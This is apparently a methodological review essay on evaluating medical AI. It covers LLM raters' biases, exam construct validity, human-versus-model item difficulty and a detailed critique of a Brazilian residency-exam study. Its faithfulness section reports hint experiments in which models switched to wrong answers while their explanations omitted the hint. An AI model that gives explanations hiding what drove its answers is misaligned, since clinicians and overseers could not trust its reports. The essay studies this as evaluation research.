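Models can rate responses more leniently or more strictly than clinicians do. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model raters accepted more responses than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models gave safety scores that were 0.95 points lower on average than those from clinicians. The paper describes the agreement as strong because scores were within one point of each other 79% to 93% of the time. That measure counts a one-point difference as agreement, so it can stay high even when one group is consistently almost a point stricter.

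*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists three documented biases in model raters: a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and a preference for their own output. It also cites a later study that found no preference for longer answers, so researchers should test for each bias in the model they plan to use.

A language model rater's consistent leniency matters little when researchers only want to rank models, because it raises every score. A preference for its own output is more serious. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this preference could distort a comparison even when the rater's overall agreement with humans looks high. In a comparison between people and models, a rater that prefers the style of model-written text would favour the models as a group.

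Using several models may not solve this, because they may share the same preferences. They may also disagree with one another. In García-Hidalgo and colleagues' study of the four Spanish exams, agreement between the model raters was only moderate. Before relying on a model as a rater, researchers should have clinicians rate a random sample of the same explanations, including some with planted errors, and report the model's agreement with the clinicians separately for human and model texts. The rater should come from a different developer than the models under test, and researchers should show it each pair of texts in both orders.

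### Testing faithfulness

Suppose two models write the adrenaline rationale in identical words, but one chose adrenaline because of the patient's low blood pressure and the other because of the senior doctor's remark. Any rater, human or model, would have to give both explanations the same score, although only one is faithful. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the models' input and see whether the answers change.

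In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the share of explanations that do so the hint verbalisation score.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line to 100 American licensing questions that simply stated which option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models usually followed it:

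| Model | Switched to the wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 69 points | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74 points | Almost none |

It is not very surprising that a model follows a direct statement from the user, but its explanation is clearly unfaithful if it leaves that statement out. Even for Claude, at least 26 of the 100 explanations must have omitted a hint that had changed the answer. A simple text-matching program searched for mentions of the hints and may have missed subtle ones. The researchers also limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens, which may have cut some explanations short.

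Hint experiments can only test influences that affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also tried to steer the models by showing them three examples in which the correct answer was always B. This barely changed the models' answers, so there was essentially no influence for their explanations to mention. A model that passes one such test may still give explanations that omit other influences.

Another method is to remove the evidence that an explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quoted part of the question at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who truthfully cited all of them would also keep the answer after losing one.

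Afolabi and colleagues also write that removals improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them. But they calculated the rate of improvement only on questions the model had originally got wrong, and GPT-5 got just eight wrong. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals harmed more answers than they improved.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. Right answers changed less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models can reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

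A simpler explanation may be that models are more likely to be right on easy questions, and their answers to those questions are harder to change. Some answers would also have changed without any removal. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, so an inconsistent model can appear more faithful. The paper's worked example counts removing "DiGeorge syndrome" as having changed the answer, but the case as printed never mentions that syndrome.

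A better experiment would also ask the unchanged question several times and remove details the model had not cited. If removing cited details changes the answer no more often than these controls do, the explanation is probably not a good guide to what drove the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a measure that compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanation credits it. This can catch concepts that the model cites without using or uses without citing.

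Researchers would need to test people's explanations in the same way before anyone could say that a model's explanations are less faithful than a doctor's. They could give volunteers the same misleading hints and count how many of those who changed their answer mentioned the hint in their explanation.

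## What equal scores say about people and models

Suppose a medical graduate and a language model both answer 80% of the questions on a licensing exam correctly. The exam board treats the graduate's score as evidence of readiness to practise. The model's score may mean something else, because the evidence on what such scores predict comes from people. Researchers therefore have to show separately that the exam has construct validity for models, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

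### From a mark to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes the use of a test score as a chain of four inferences, each needing its own evidence. García-Hidalgo and colleagues applied this chain to the twelve model settings they tested on Spain's four entrance exams of January 2026.

| Inference | What it means for the graduate | What the Spanish data support for a model |
|---|---|---|
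| Scoring | The mark correctly records their answers | The recorded answers match the official key |
| Generalisation | They would score about the same on another version of the exam | Only results on these items, with these settings |
| Extrapolation | They can do the medical work that the exam samples | Nothing yet |
| Decision | The board is right to let them practise | Nothing yet |

For people, extrapolation relies on much that the score leaves out. The graduate has spent years at medical school and examined patients under supervision. Someone who knows which drug comes first in anaphylaxis has usually also learned to notice when a patient is wheezing, so examiners can test the knowledge and assume much of the rest. Knowledge and practical skill may go together in a model as well, but the exam board's evidence can't show that.

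The psychologist Samuel Messick identified two main threats to construct validity. An exam may capture too little of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a written paper can't test whether someone can feel an enlarged spleen. Scores may also be affected by something unrelated to that ability, such as exam technique in people or contamination in models.

Examiners can also test whether a score means the same thing in two groups of people by comparing candidates with equal overall scores and looking for items that one group finds unusually hard. This requires each person's answers, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only the number of candidates who chose each option. Developers of AI tests often skip this kind of validation. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

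### Do models find the same questions hard?

The Spanish study is the most detailed item-by-item comparison of people and models. It covered 839 valid items, and the best of the twelve settings scored 94.8%. On the 828 items with complete data, the settings averaged 93.2%, and candidates averaged 62.5% on the questions they answered.

Models tend to do worse on the items that candidates find harder, but the relationship is looser than it should be if models were simply very good candidates. The rank correlation between human facility and model facility was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 means the same order of difficulty. It ranged from 0.30 on the doctors' exam to 0.49 on the psychologists', and Cirkel and colleagues found 0.32 and 0.33 on the two German exams. On the hardest tenth of the Spanish items, average model facility was still 72%.

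High scores weaken the correlation by themselves, because the models' results can't show which of the 668 items that all twelve settings answered correctly is hardest. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simulation to work out how much this matters:

1. They took each item's difficulty from the share of candidates who answered it correctly.
2. They gave simulated models the same advantage on every item, large enough to match the real models' average score.
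3. They simulated the models' answers and calculated the correlation with human facility.
4. They repeated this 2,000 times.

The advantage applies to the odds of a right answer. Multiplying the candidates' odds by about 13 roughly reproduces the models' average, and it has these effects:

| Candidates who answer correctly | Chance that the simulated model does |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
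| 25% | 81% |
| 10% | 59% |

The simulated models had an average correlation of 0.63 with human facility, and none of the 2,000 simulations gave a value as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted 51 items that all twelve settings would answer correctly but fewer than half of candidates would, whereas the actual number was 147. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that the results don't fit a uniformly stronger candidate as simulated here. They do not claim that people and models use two separate abilities.

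Even that conclusion needs a caveat. Six of the twelve settings use the same model, GPT-5.2, and the other six use three related Claude models, so they tend to get the same items right and wrong. A rough calculation from the published averages gives about 45 such items for twelve independent test-takers, close to the predicted 51. If all twelve settings always gave the same result on an item, the same calculation would give nearly 200 such items and a correlation below 0.3. The real figures, 147 and 0.40, are in between.

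One strong doctor who sat the exam twelve times would probably look odd by this measure too, because every doctor has gaps, and a cardiologist's differ from the average candidate's. A fair human control would correlate the answers of a few top-scoring candidates with everyone else's. If the result were also about 0.40, the models' result would not be peculiar. The data for this may already exist, since Benito and colleagues used 5,066 individual answer sheets from an earlier Spanish exam.

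The study's most striking contrast has an ordinary explanation. Models averaged 80%, against 24% for candidates, on the 147 items where the candidates' most popular answer was wrong, which can look like immunity to human misconceptions. But a uniformly stronger candidate would also get about 80% of such items right, as the table shows. (By coincidence, this set is the same size as the 147 items that were hard for people and perfect for models. Only 77 items are in both.)

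### Two null results and an audit by models

When the models made mistakes, they tended to make the same ones as people. Of their 672 wrong answers, 63.7% were the distractor that candidates chose most often. Random choice among three distractors would give 33%, but some distractors are more tempting than others. A better baseline is a model that chooses distractors in the same proportions as the candidates who missed the item, which would pick the most common one 64.9% of the time. The difference was −1.25 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 2.2. The true uncertainty is larger, because the researchers chose this baseline after seeing the data and the errors come from only about 160 items, but the results don't suggest that models make unusual kinds of errors.

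Surface cues, such as a conspicuously long correct option, also had no detectable effect on the models' accuracy. After adjusting for how hard the items were for people, the models' odds ratio for a right answer was 0.87 (0.72 to 1.04) on items that a simple program could solve from such cues, so if anything they did slightly worse on these items. The program in effect measured little more than option length, so this result doesn't rule out subtler shortcuts.

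García-Hidalgo and colleagues also had Claude Opus label the models' explanations. It attributed 39.1% of 253 wrong answers to gaps in knowledge and 26.9% to faulty reasoning. Among 238 right answers from GPT-5.2, it labeled 59.2% as recall and 35.3% as clinical reasoning, though clinical reasoning was the more common label on the doctors' exam. It labeled 92.4% of the explanations for right answers as faithful, but nobody can establish faithfulness from the text alone.

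No clinician checked these labels, and a second Claude model often disagreed with them. Opus flagged 6.3% of the wrong answers as potentially dangerous and Sonnet flagged 11.7%, with a kappa of 0.38 between them. The labels are useful for deciding what to investigate next, but they can't show whether the models reasoned like doctors.

The researchers ran each setting once, so some of the differences in model facility are due to chance. They also gave the models the nursing and pharmacy items without their images, which candidates had. This affected 24 of the 828 items, and the models scored 71.2% on them, against 95.1% on the other items in those two exams. Some items therefore look hard for models only because the images were missing.

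### Why an item is hard for people

Recording only right or wrong also hides some of the agreement between people and models about which questions are hard, because a model can answer two questions correctly but give the correct option a much lower probability on the one that people find harder. Xiong and colleagues measured this probability on American licensing questions. For the best model on each measure, it correlated with human difficulty at 0.327, compared with 0.270 for whether the answer was right. On the exam for physician assistants, the figures were 0.386 and 0.269.

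In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, the same researchers (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) then gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of items with their real difficulty and had it describe what separated the hard ones from the easy ones. Items were easy when every clue pointed the same way. In one easy item, a man snores loudly and is drowsy in the daytime, the question names sleep apnoea, and the correct supporting finding is obesity. Misleading clues and closely competing options made items harder, while question length and the presence of an image mattered little.

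These patterns are plausible, but giving them to other models did not consistently improve those models' predictions of question difficulty. The patterns are hypotheses that item writers could test by adding a misleading clue to an easy question and giving both versions to candidates.

### Taking the options away

Another way to find out what a score means is to change the question format and see how much the score drops. In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported results for twelve models on 2,576 public exam questions, with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Larger models outscored smaller models from the same family by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

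Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options, by eliminating bad ones or recognising the right one. They are probably right, but several other things also contributed to the fall in scores.

Removing the answer options also removes lucky guesses. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random among four options, a score of 82.3% would mean it knew about 76.4% of the answers. Guessing could then account for about six of the 31 points.

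Some questions also make no sense without their options. One in the set asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, but the answer marked correct is only one of many true statements. Questions that depend on their options made up at least half of the Spanish exams that Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues reviewed. Such questions can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because average accuracy also fell by about 28 points on MedBullets, a set of patient cases where a doctor could usually name a diagnosis or treatment without seeing the options.

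Some models may also have reasoned less without the answer options. The twelve models used about 2,180 tokens per question with options and 690 without. These totals include the prompt, which may have been shorter in the second test, but a shorter prompt can't explain why Qwen 3.5 9B went from about 5,700 tokens to 530. With the options, Llama 3.1 8B used only about 1,700 tokens, prompt included, so Qwen must have generated roughly 4,000 per question. Without them, Qwen almost stopped reasoning at length, which may explain part of the fall in its score.

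The marking seems sound. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the key, and an independent expert, a vet, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. But two of the 50 keys looked wrong to the expert, and a free-text answer is more likely than a multiple-choice answer to be right in a way the key doesn't allow for.

The study did not test doctors. They would surely lose points without options too, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The researchers could give each doctor a random half of the questions with options and the other half without, so that no one saw the same question twice, and have the same judge mark the free answers. If doctors fell from 80% to 50%, the drop would reflect the format more than anything specific to models. If they fell only to 70%, it would show that models depend on the options far more than doctors do.

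The same control would help with the reconstruction test, in which models rebuilt some questions from their options alone. The models' advantage on these questions grew from 7.4 points to 14.5 when they had to answer without options, which could reflect memory or just easier topics. Doctors who had never seen the questions could try to rebuild them from the same options, which would show how often ordinary medical knowledge is enough.

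### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 American licensing questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the other options unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Fall in points |
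|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle three models share a row because the paper's text and table differ on which model had which fall. The published confidence intervals are also a problem because their limits are all exact multiples of 1/74, so they apparently come from a version of the test with 74 questions.

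Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same, but the task is different. A candidate only has to find the best option in the original version, but has to reject every remaining option in the new one, and good distractors are designed to be partly right. If an item asks for the most likely diagnosis and Guillain-Barré syndrome is no longer listed, a sensible doctor might choose the next most likely disease.

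Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, so it is unclear how much the scores of people who do reason would fall. If doctors lost 20 points, o3-mini's loss of 16 would be weak evidence that it was matching patterns. The comparison between the six models, all now old, is more informative because they answered the same questions. The two reasoning models lost much less than the other four, which suggests that working through a problem helps when the expected answer is missing.

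*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a similar substitution, but only on questions the model has already answered correctly, so the score can only stay the same or fall. Because some models would miss a few of those questions on a second attempt even if nothing had changed, the test needs a repeat of the original questions as well as a human group.

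### From exam scores to patients

The debate over whether AI will outperform doctors is mostly about evidence other than exam scores. In an August 2026 opinion essay in JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that AI working alone will probably give better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors, with or without AI. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at obtaining information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.

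According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their evidence includes these results on clinical tasks:

| System and task | AI | Doctors | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, taking a medical history | 85% favourable ratings | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| OpenAI's o3, naming the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex real-world cases |
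| Microsoft's diagnostic system, reaching the diagnosis within a budget | About four times as often as doctors | No colleagues, textbooks or internet | 56 difficult cases |
| A voice assistant, adjusting insulin | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days | Randomised trial with patients |

None of these is a licensing exam. A simulated consultation is closer to practice than a multiple-choice item, because the AI has to find out what is wrong by asking. Using a 99% exam score to support the essay's argument would therefore require a much larger extrapolation than the essay makes. Its own extrapolation is still considerable, and the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. The insulin trial involved real patients, but adjusting one drug is a narrow task, and part of the benefit may have come from more frequent contact.

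The essay's second step, that a supervising doctor will eventually harm patients by overruling good advice, is more controversial. Emanuel and colleagues infer this from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse. Their inference depends on the AI being better at the whole task. If an experiment supplies a complete and accurate case, a doctor gets no credit for noticing that the patient's records are wrong or that the patient has misunderstood a question.

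John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected to a JAMA essay claiming that AI has surpassed human doctors. According to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that some of the studies the essay cited were simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion. He also pointed to a study published in February 2026 in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) likewise notes that most comparisons of doctors and AI rely on simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

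The study with real users is an important counterpoint, because a system that can give the right answer is of little use to a patient who leaves out the crucial symptom. But the study does not show that supervision by doctors would solve this problem. A chatbot that asked better questions might help as much, and AMIE's ratings suggest this is possible, at least with simulated patients.

Technology Networks describes another study, in which 21 models worked through clinical scenarios. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but the models did poorly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses to test. Exam questions usually resemble the final step, with the important findings already collected. The low scores on earlier steps don't show that doctors would do better, which would require testing doctors on the same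 cases.

Some critics accept much of the essay's forecast about accuracy. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI eventually to turn messy real cases into accurate summaries, which many people had thought only doctors could do. Wachter disagrees about how much else doctors contribute and whether patients will keep valuing it, questions that no diagnostic test can settle. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, urges caution for a different reason, drawing on decades of efforts to improve the quality of care. Health services traditionally judge quality by structure, process and outcomes. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and patients benefit only if the right treatment follows and works.

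Both sides also have a financial interest in the answer. Among the essay's four authors, Neal Khosla runs the virtual care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association represents the profession whose role is in question. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a good reason to rely on the studies.

The two sides are partly talking about different years. Emanuel and colleagues predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030, and neither weak results from today's chatbots nor strong results on simulated cases settle whether they are right. The most direct test would randomly assign real patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone with an emergency backup, and compare their health afterwards. Medical Economics notes that liability, regulation and payment rules currently limit testing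 of AI alone in live care.

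## Checking one study: ten models and the São Paulo residency exam

In *Zero-shot Performance of Generative AI in Brazilian Portuguese Medical Exam*, Truyts, Rabelo and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on the exam for residency places at the University of São Paulo's teaching hospital. They provide human data only for accuracy, although the abstract says they also compared the models with human candidates on processing time and the coherence of explanations.

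The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The best of them got about 70% of the São Paulo questions right, while newer models score above 98% on the German exams. The study's design is still worth checking because other researchers could make the same choices with any model.

### The design

The exam took place on 10 December 2023 and had 120 questions with four options each. The examiners later cancelled three, which left 74 text-only questions and 43 with images, such as heart tracings, skin photographs and X-rays. Truyts and colleagues ran three experiments:

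| Experiment | Models | Questions | Runs | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy and time | All ten | 74 text-only | 5 | Candidates' public scores on the whole exam |
| 2. Accuracy and time | Four Claude models | All 117 | 5 | Candidates' public scores on the whole exam |
| 3. Explanations | Claude 3 Opus | All 117 | 1 | None |

The Claude models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six were GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R+ and Amazon's Titan Text. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's image processing, so they tested it only on the text questions. "Zero-shot" in the title means the prompts contained no worked examples. The researchers asked each model for an answer and a detailed explanation.

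### Text-only scores against whole-exam scores

Truyts and colleagues acknowledge that they could not split the human scores by type of question, because only candidates' total scores are public. In the first experiment, they therefore compared the models' scores on 74 text questions with candidates' scores on the whole exam. Candidates most often scored about 65% to 70%, and the median was slightly lower. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 72.97% and appeared to beat most candidates.

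On the whole exam, the same model scored 54.70%, less than five points above the mark below which the examiners eliminate candidates. The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how the four Claude models did on the image questions, if their accuracy on the text questions was the same in both experiments:

| Model | Text questions | Whole exam | Implied score on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
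| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.3% | 69.6% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.5% | 63.6% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.0% | 54.7% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.4% | 44.4% | 15% |

Random guessing would score 25% on average, so poor image reading alone is unlikely to explain Haiku's score of 15%. Some of its replies may have contained no usable answer, or it may have done worse on the text questions the second time.

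Candidates may also have found the image questions harder. If the difference was the same as for German students, the candidates' average on the text questions would be 1.4 to 2.6 points above their average on the whole exam, which would remove part of Claude 3 Sonnet's apparent lead in the first experiment. The second experiment is the fairer comparison, and in it only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the peak of the human distribution.

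The makeup of the human group is also unclear. The exam rules, published in the São Paulo state gazette (Diário Oficial, 2023), eliminate anyone who scores under 50% and let senior medical students sit the exam for practice. Truyts and colleagues do not report the number of candidates or say whether their distribution includes eliminated or practice candidates. Leaving out eliminated candidates would raise the median, while including practice candidates would probably lower it.

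### Cancelled questions and double letters

Under the exam rules, everyone present received the points for the three cancelled questions. Truyts and colleagues left those questions out of the models' scores but don't mention adjusting the candidates' scores. A candidate who answered 81 of the 117 valid questions correctly (69.2%) would have an official score of 84 out of 120 (70.0%). Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same three points would raise its score from 69.6% to 70.3%, so the comparison slightly understates how well it did.

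A more serious question is which answers the examiners accepted. The final answer key, in Universidade de São Paulo's *Provas de Áreas Básicas e de Acesso Direto* (2023), confirms that they cancelled questions 55, 79 and 110 in one version of the exam. It also shows two letters beside questions 53, 56, 65, 68 and 69. The examiners may have accepted both answers or replaced the first with the second. Some of the pairs are out of alphabetical order ("B A" and "D B"), which would fit a replacement, but the key includes no explanation.

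Truyts and colleagues do not mention these five questions. If they marked all five incorrectly, a model's score on the whole exam could be off by up to 4.3 points. Question 65 is especially worth checking because one of the three physicians accepted Claude 3 Opus's explanation for it, even though the study counted the answer as wrong. The model may have chosen the other letter.

### Had the models seen the exam?

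Truyts and colleagues state that none of the models saw the questions during training, but they don't give the models' training cut-off dates. The exam rules called for posting the question booklets online after the exam ended on 10 December 2023. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so some of their cut-offs could fall after that date.

Scores of about 70% make it unlikely that any model had memorised the whole exam, but models may still have seen some of the questions before.

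### An interval that leaves out the questions

Claude 3 Sonnet got 54 of the 74 text questions right in each of its five runs. The reported 95% confidence interval for its accuracy, 72.1% to 73.8%, accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions. Because the model's five scores were identical, the interval's width apparently comes from variation in the other models' scores, through a statistical correction for repeated measures.

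The Wilson interval, which accounts for which questions were chosen, runs from 61.9% to 81.8%, about twelve times as wide. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole exam, the Wilson interval runs from roughly 61% to 77%. On another exam of the same kind, that model could plausibly have scored below the median candidate or well above them.

The same problem affects the ranking of the models. Truyts and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet was significantly more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the text questions, but the average difference was only two questions. If the models disagreed on only those two, McNemar's test would give P = .5, and any further disagreements would raise P. The five runs show that the difference is repeatable on these 74 questions, but they don't show that Claude 3 Sonnet knows more medicine.

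Several figures in the text about human candidates also differ from those in the results tables:

| Result | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, text questions | 75% | 72.97% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, text questions | 69.1% | 61.35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, text questions | 68.3% | 66.22% |
| Command R+, text questions | 61.4% | 59.46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, whole exam | 61.1% | 44.44% |

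The text attributes the 44.4% score to "Claude-3-instant", which is not among the ten models. The tables are the safer source because they include the lowest and highest scores from the five runs, and those scores match whole numbers of questions. But the tables contain at least one apparent misprint. They list the upper limit for Claude 3 Opus on the whole exam as 64.11%, but it should probably be 65.11%, which is as far from the average as the lower limit.

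### Five identical times

Truyts and colleagues timed only the models. Candidates had up to six hours, or three minutes per question, and could not leave during the first three hours, but these limits don't show how long they actually took.

The models' average times on text questions ranged from 4.02 seconds for the smaller Llama 3 to 18.50 seconds for Claude 3 Opus. These times include writing an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo ran through a hospital service connected to a private server, while most of the other models ran through Amazon's cloud service, so the times are not directly comparable.

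GPT-4 Turbo averaged 14.70 seconds per question in each of the five runs, with a standard deviation of zero. Answering 74 questions at that speed takes about 18 minutes, so the five totals would have to agree to within about seven seconds. Independent calls to a server would rarely match so closely, and the average times of all nine other models varied between runs.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was also identical in every run. Claude 3 Sonnet and both Llama models had identical accuracy across runs too, even though their times varied, so this alone isn't suspicious. But GPT-4 Turbo's identical times suggest that the software reused saved replies or that someone recorded a single run five times. Truyts and colleagues have published their data and scripts, so another researcher may be able to find out what happened. Until then, it is safer to treat GPT-4 Turbo's five results as one run.

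### What "concordant" meant

In the third experiment, three specialists in internal medicine independently rated Claude 3 Opus's explanations. They called an explanation concordant if it was consistent with the chosen answer, interpreted the question correctly and gave a valid rationale. They called it unsafe if it could plausibly mislead a physician or harm a patient.

| Number of explanations | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 |
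|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, out of 71 for right answers | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Concordant, out of 45 for wrong answers | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Unsafe, out of 71 for right answers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Unsafe, out of 45 for wrong answers | 42 | 35 | 41 |

The right and wrong answers add up to 116, so one of the 117 is missing. The explanations also seem to come from a separate run, because they include only 71 right answers, and the model's lowest score in the second experiment was 73.

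Between 7% and 18% of the explanations for wrong answers were concordant. Kung and colleagues found 85% concordance for ChatGPT when it had to justify its choice, but they checked only whether the explanation matched the answer. In the São Paulo study, an explanation also had to be medically valid, which is hard to achieve when arguing for a wrong option, so we can infer little about coherence from the low figure.

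Truyts and colleagues looked at coherence separately in a follow-up review. Claude 3 Opus's explanation matched its chosen option for 70 of its 71 right answers and 41 of its 45 wrong ones. It was therefore nearly as coherent when wrong as when right, so a student could not have used coherence to spot its mistakes. This finding is more useful than the headline concordance figures, but the researchers say little about it in their discussion.

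### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the questions

The physicians accepted similar numbers of explanations but mostly rejected different ones. Truyts and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which gives high values when nearly all ratings fall in one category. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same published counts, is much lower:

| Physicians | Right answers: AC1 | Right answers: kappa | Wrong answers: AC1 | Wrong answers: kappa |
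|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

Among the right answers, physician 1 rejected five explanations and physician 2 rejected three. The agreement table shows one that both rejected, but their lists of rejected questions have none in common. (Changing question 86 to 89 in physician 1's list would make the counts fit for all three pairs, so this may be a misprint.)

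For the wrong answers, the kappas are all close to zero. The physicians agreed that most of the explanations were bad, but agreed on which few were acceptable no more often than chance would predict. These kappas are imprecise because so few explanations were acceptable, but a published AC1 of 0.82 still makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Truyts and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians flagged different questions.

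Rating harm separately added information for two of the three physicians. Physician 1 accepted eight explanations for wrong answers but rated seven of them unsafe, and physician 2 accepted three and rated all of them unsafe. Physician 3's harm ratings added nothing to their concordance ratings, because in all 116 cases they rated accepted explanations safe and rejected ones unsafe.

The study did not collect explanations from candidates, so it cannot show whether Claude 3 Opus explained its answers better or worse than people do. It also did not test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

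### Was Portuguese the problem?

Truyts and colleagues suggest that the models did worse partly because they took the exam in Portuguese. They cite an earlier study of Spain's residency exam, in which GPT-4 scored 87.91% in English and 86.81% in Spanish. That difference is small, and it is for Spanish rather than Portuguese. Truyts and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the effect directly because they had no English version of the São Paulo questions.

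Language probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall, because models scored higher on another Brazilian exam in Portuguese. *Benchmarking open-source large language models on Portuguese Revalida multiple-choice questions* (2025) used 399 text questions from Brazil's exam for doctors who qualified abroad. Claude Opus scored 83.8% on these questions, compared with 70.5% on the São Paulo text questions. Llama 3 70B scored 77.5% in its instruction-tuned version, compared with 58.1% in São Paulo, and Mixtral 8x7B scored 63.7%, compared with 52.2%.

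All these questions were in Portuguese, so language can't explain the differences in results between the two exams. The São Paulo questions may be harder, or the prompts may have mattered, since the Revalida study asked only for the correct option. Some of the Revalida questions, which date from 2020 to 2023, also had longer to get into training data. The models might still have done better in English on both exams, but only a test with the same questions in both languages could show that.

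### What the study supports

The study also has strengths. Truyts and colleagues used a recent, high-stakes exam in its original language, left out the cancelled questions and ran most of the tests five times. They showed the whole distribution of candidates' scores instead of only an average. They also rated harm separately and published their data, so readers can investigate many of the problems above.

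| Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near the middle of the candidates on this exam | Yes, with some doubt about the answer key and who the candidates were |
| Several models beat the median candidate on text questions | No, because candidates' scores on those questions are unknown |
| Image questions lowered the scores of some models | Yes, though missing answers may explain part of the drop |
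| The models answered faster than candidates | No, because nobody timed the candidates |
| Claude 3 Opus's explanations usually matched its answers | Yes, including most of its wrong answers |
| Its explanations were as good as a doctor's | No, because there were no human explanations |
| Portuguese lowered the models' scores | No, because there was no English version |

Truyts and colleagues write that even the best models were about as accurate as a median applicant or slightly better, which is a fair description of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the whole exam. They also conclude that the results show potential for use in clinical work, but an exam score can't support that conclusion.

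### A better repeat

The study would improve most if FUVEST, the foundation that runs the exam, provided the share of candidates who answered each question correctly. Researchers could then compare people and models separately on the text and image questions, and leave the cancelled questions out of both groups' scores. FUVEST could also explain the double letters in the answer key. If it can't release these per-question results, the researchers should compare only whole-exam scores, with the three free points included for both groups.

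The researchers should use an exam held after the release of every model they test, and publish each model's exact version and training cut-off. One exam of this size leaves a margin of error of about eight points for a model that scores 70%. Adding exams from other Brazilian residency programmes in the same season could bring the total to about 600 questions and reduce the margin to less than four points, without relying on older exams that may be in the models' training data. The researchers should also repeat the image questions without the images.

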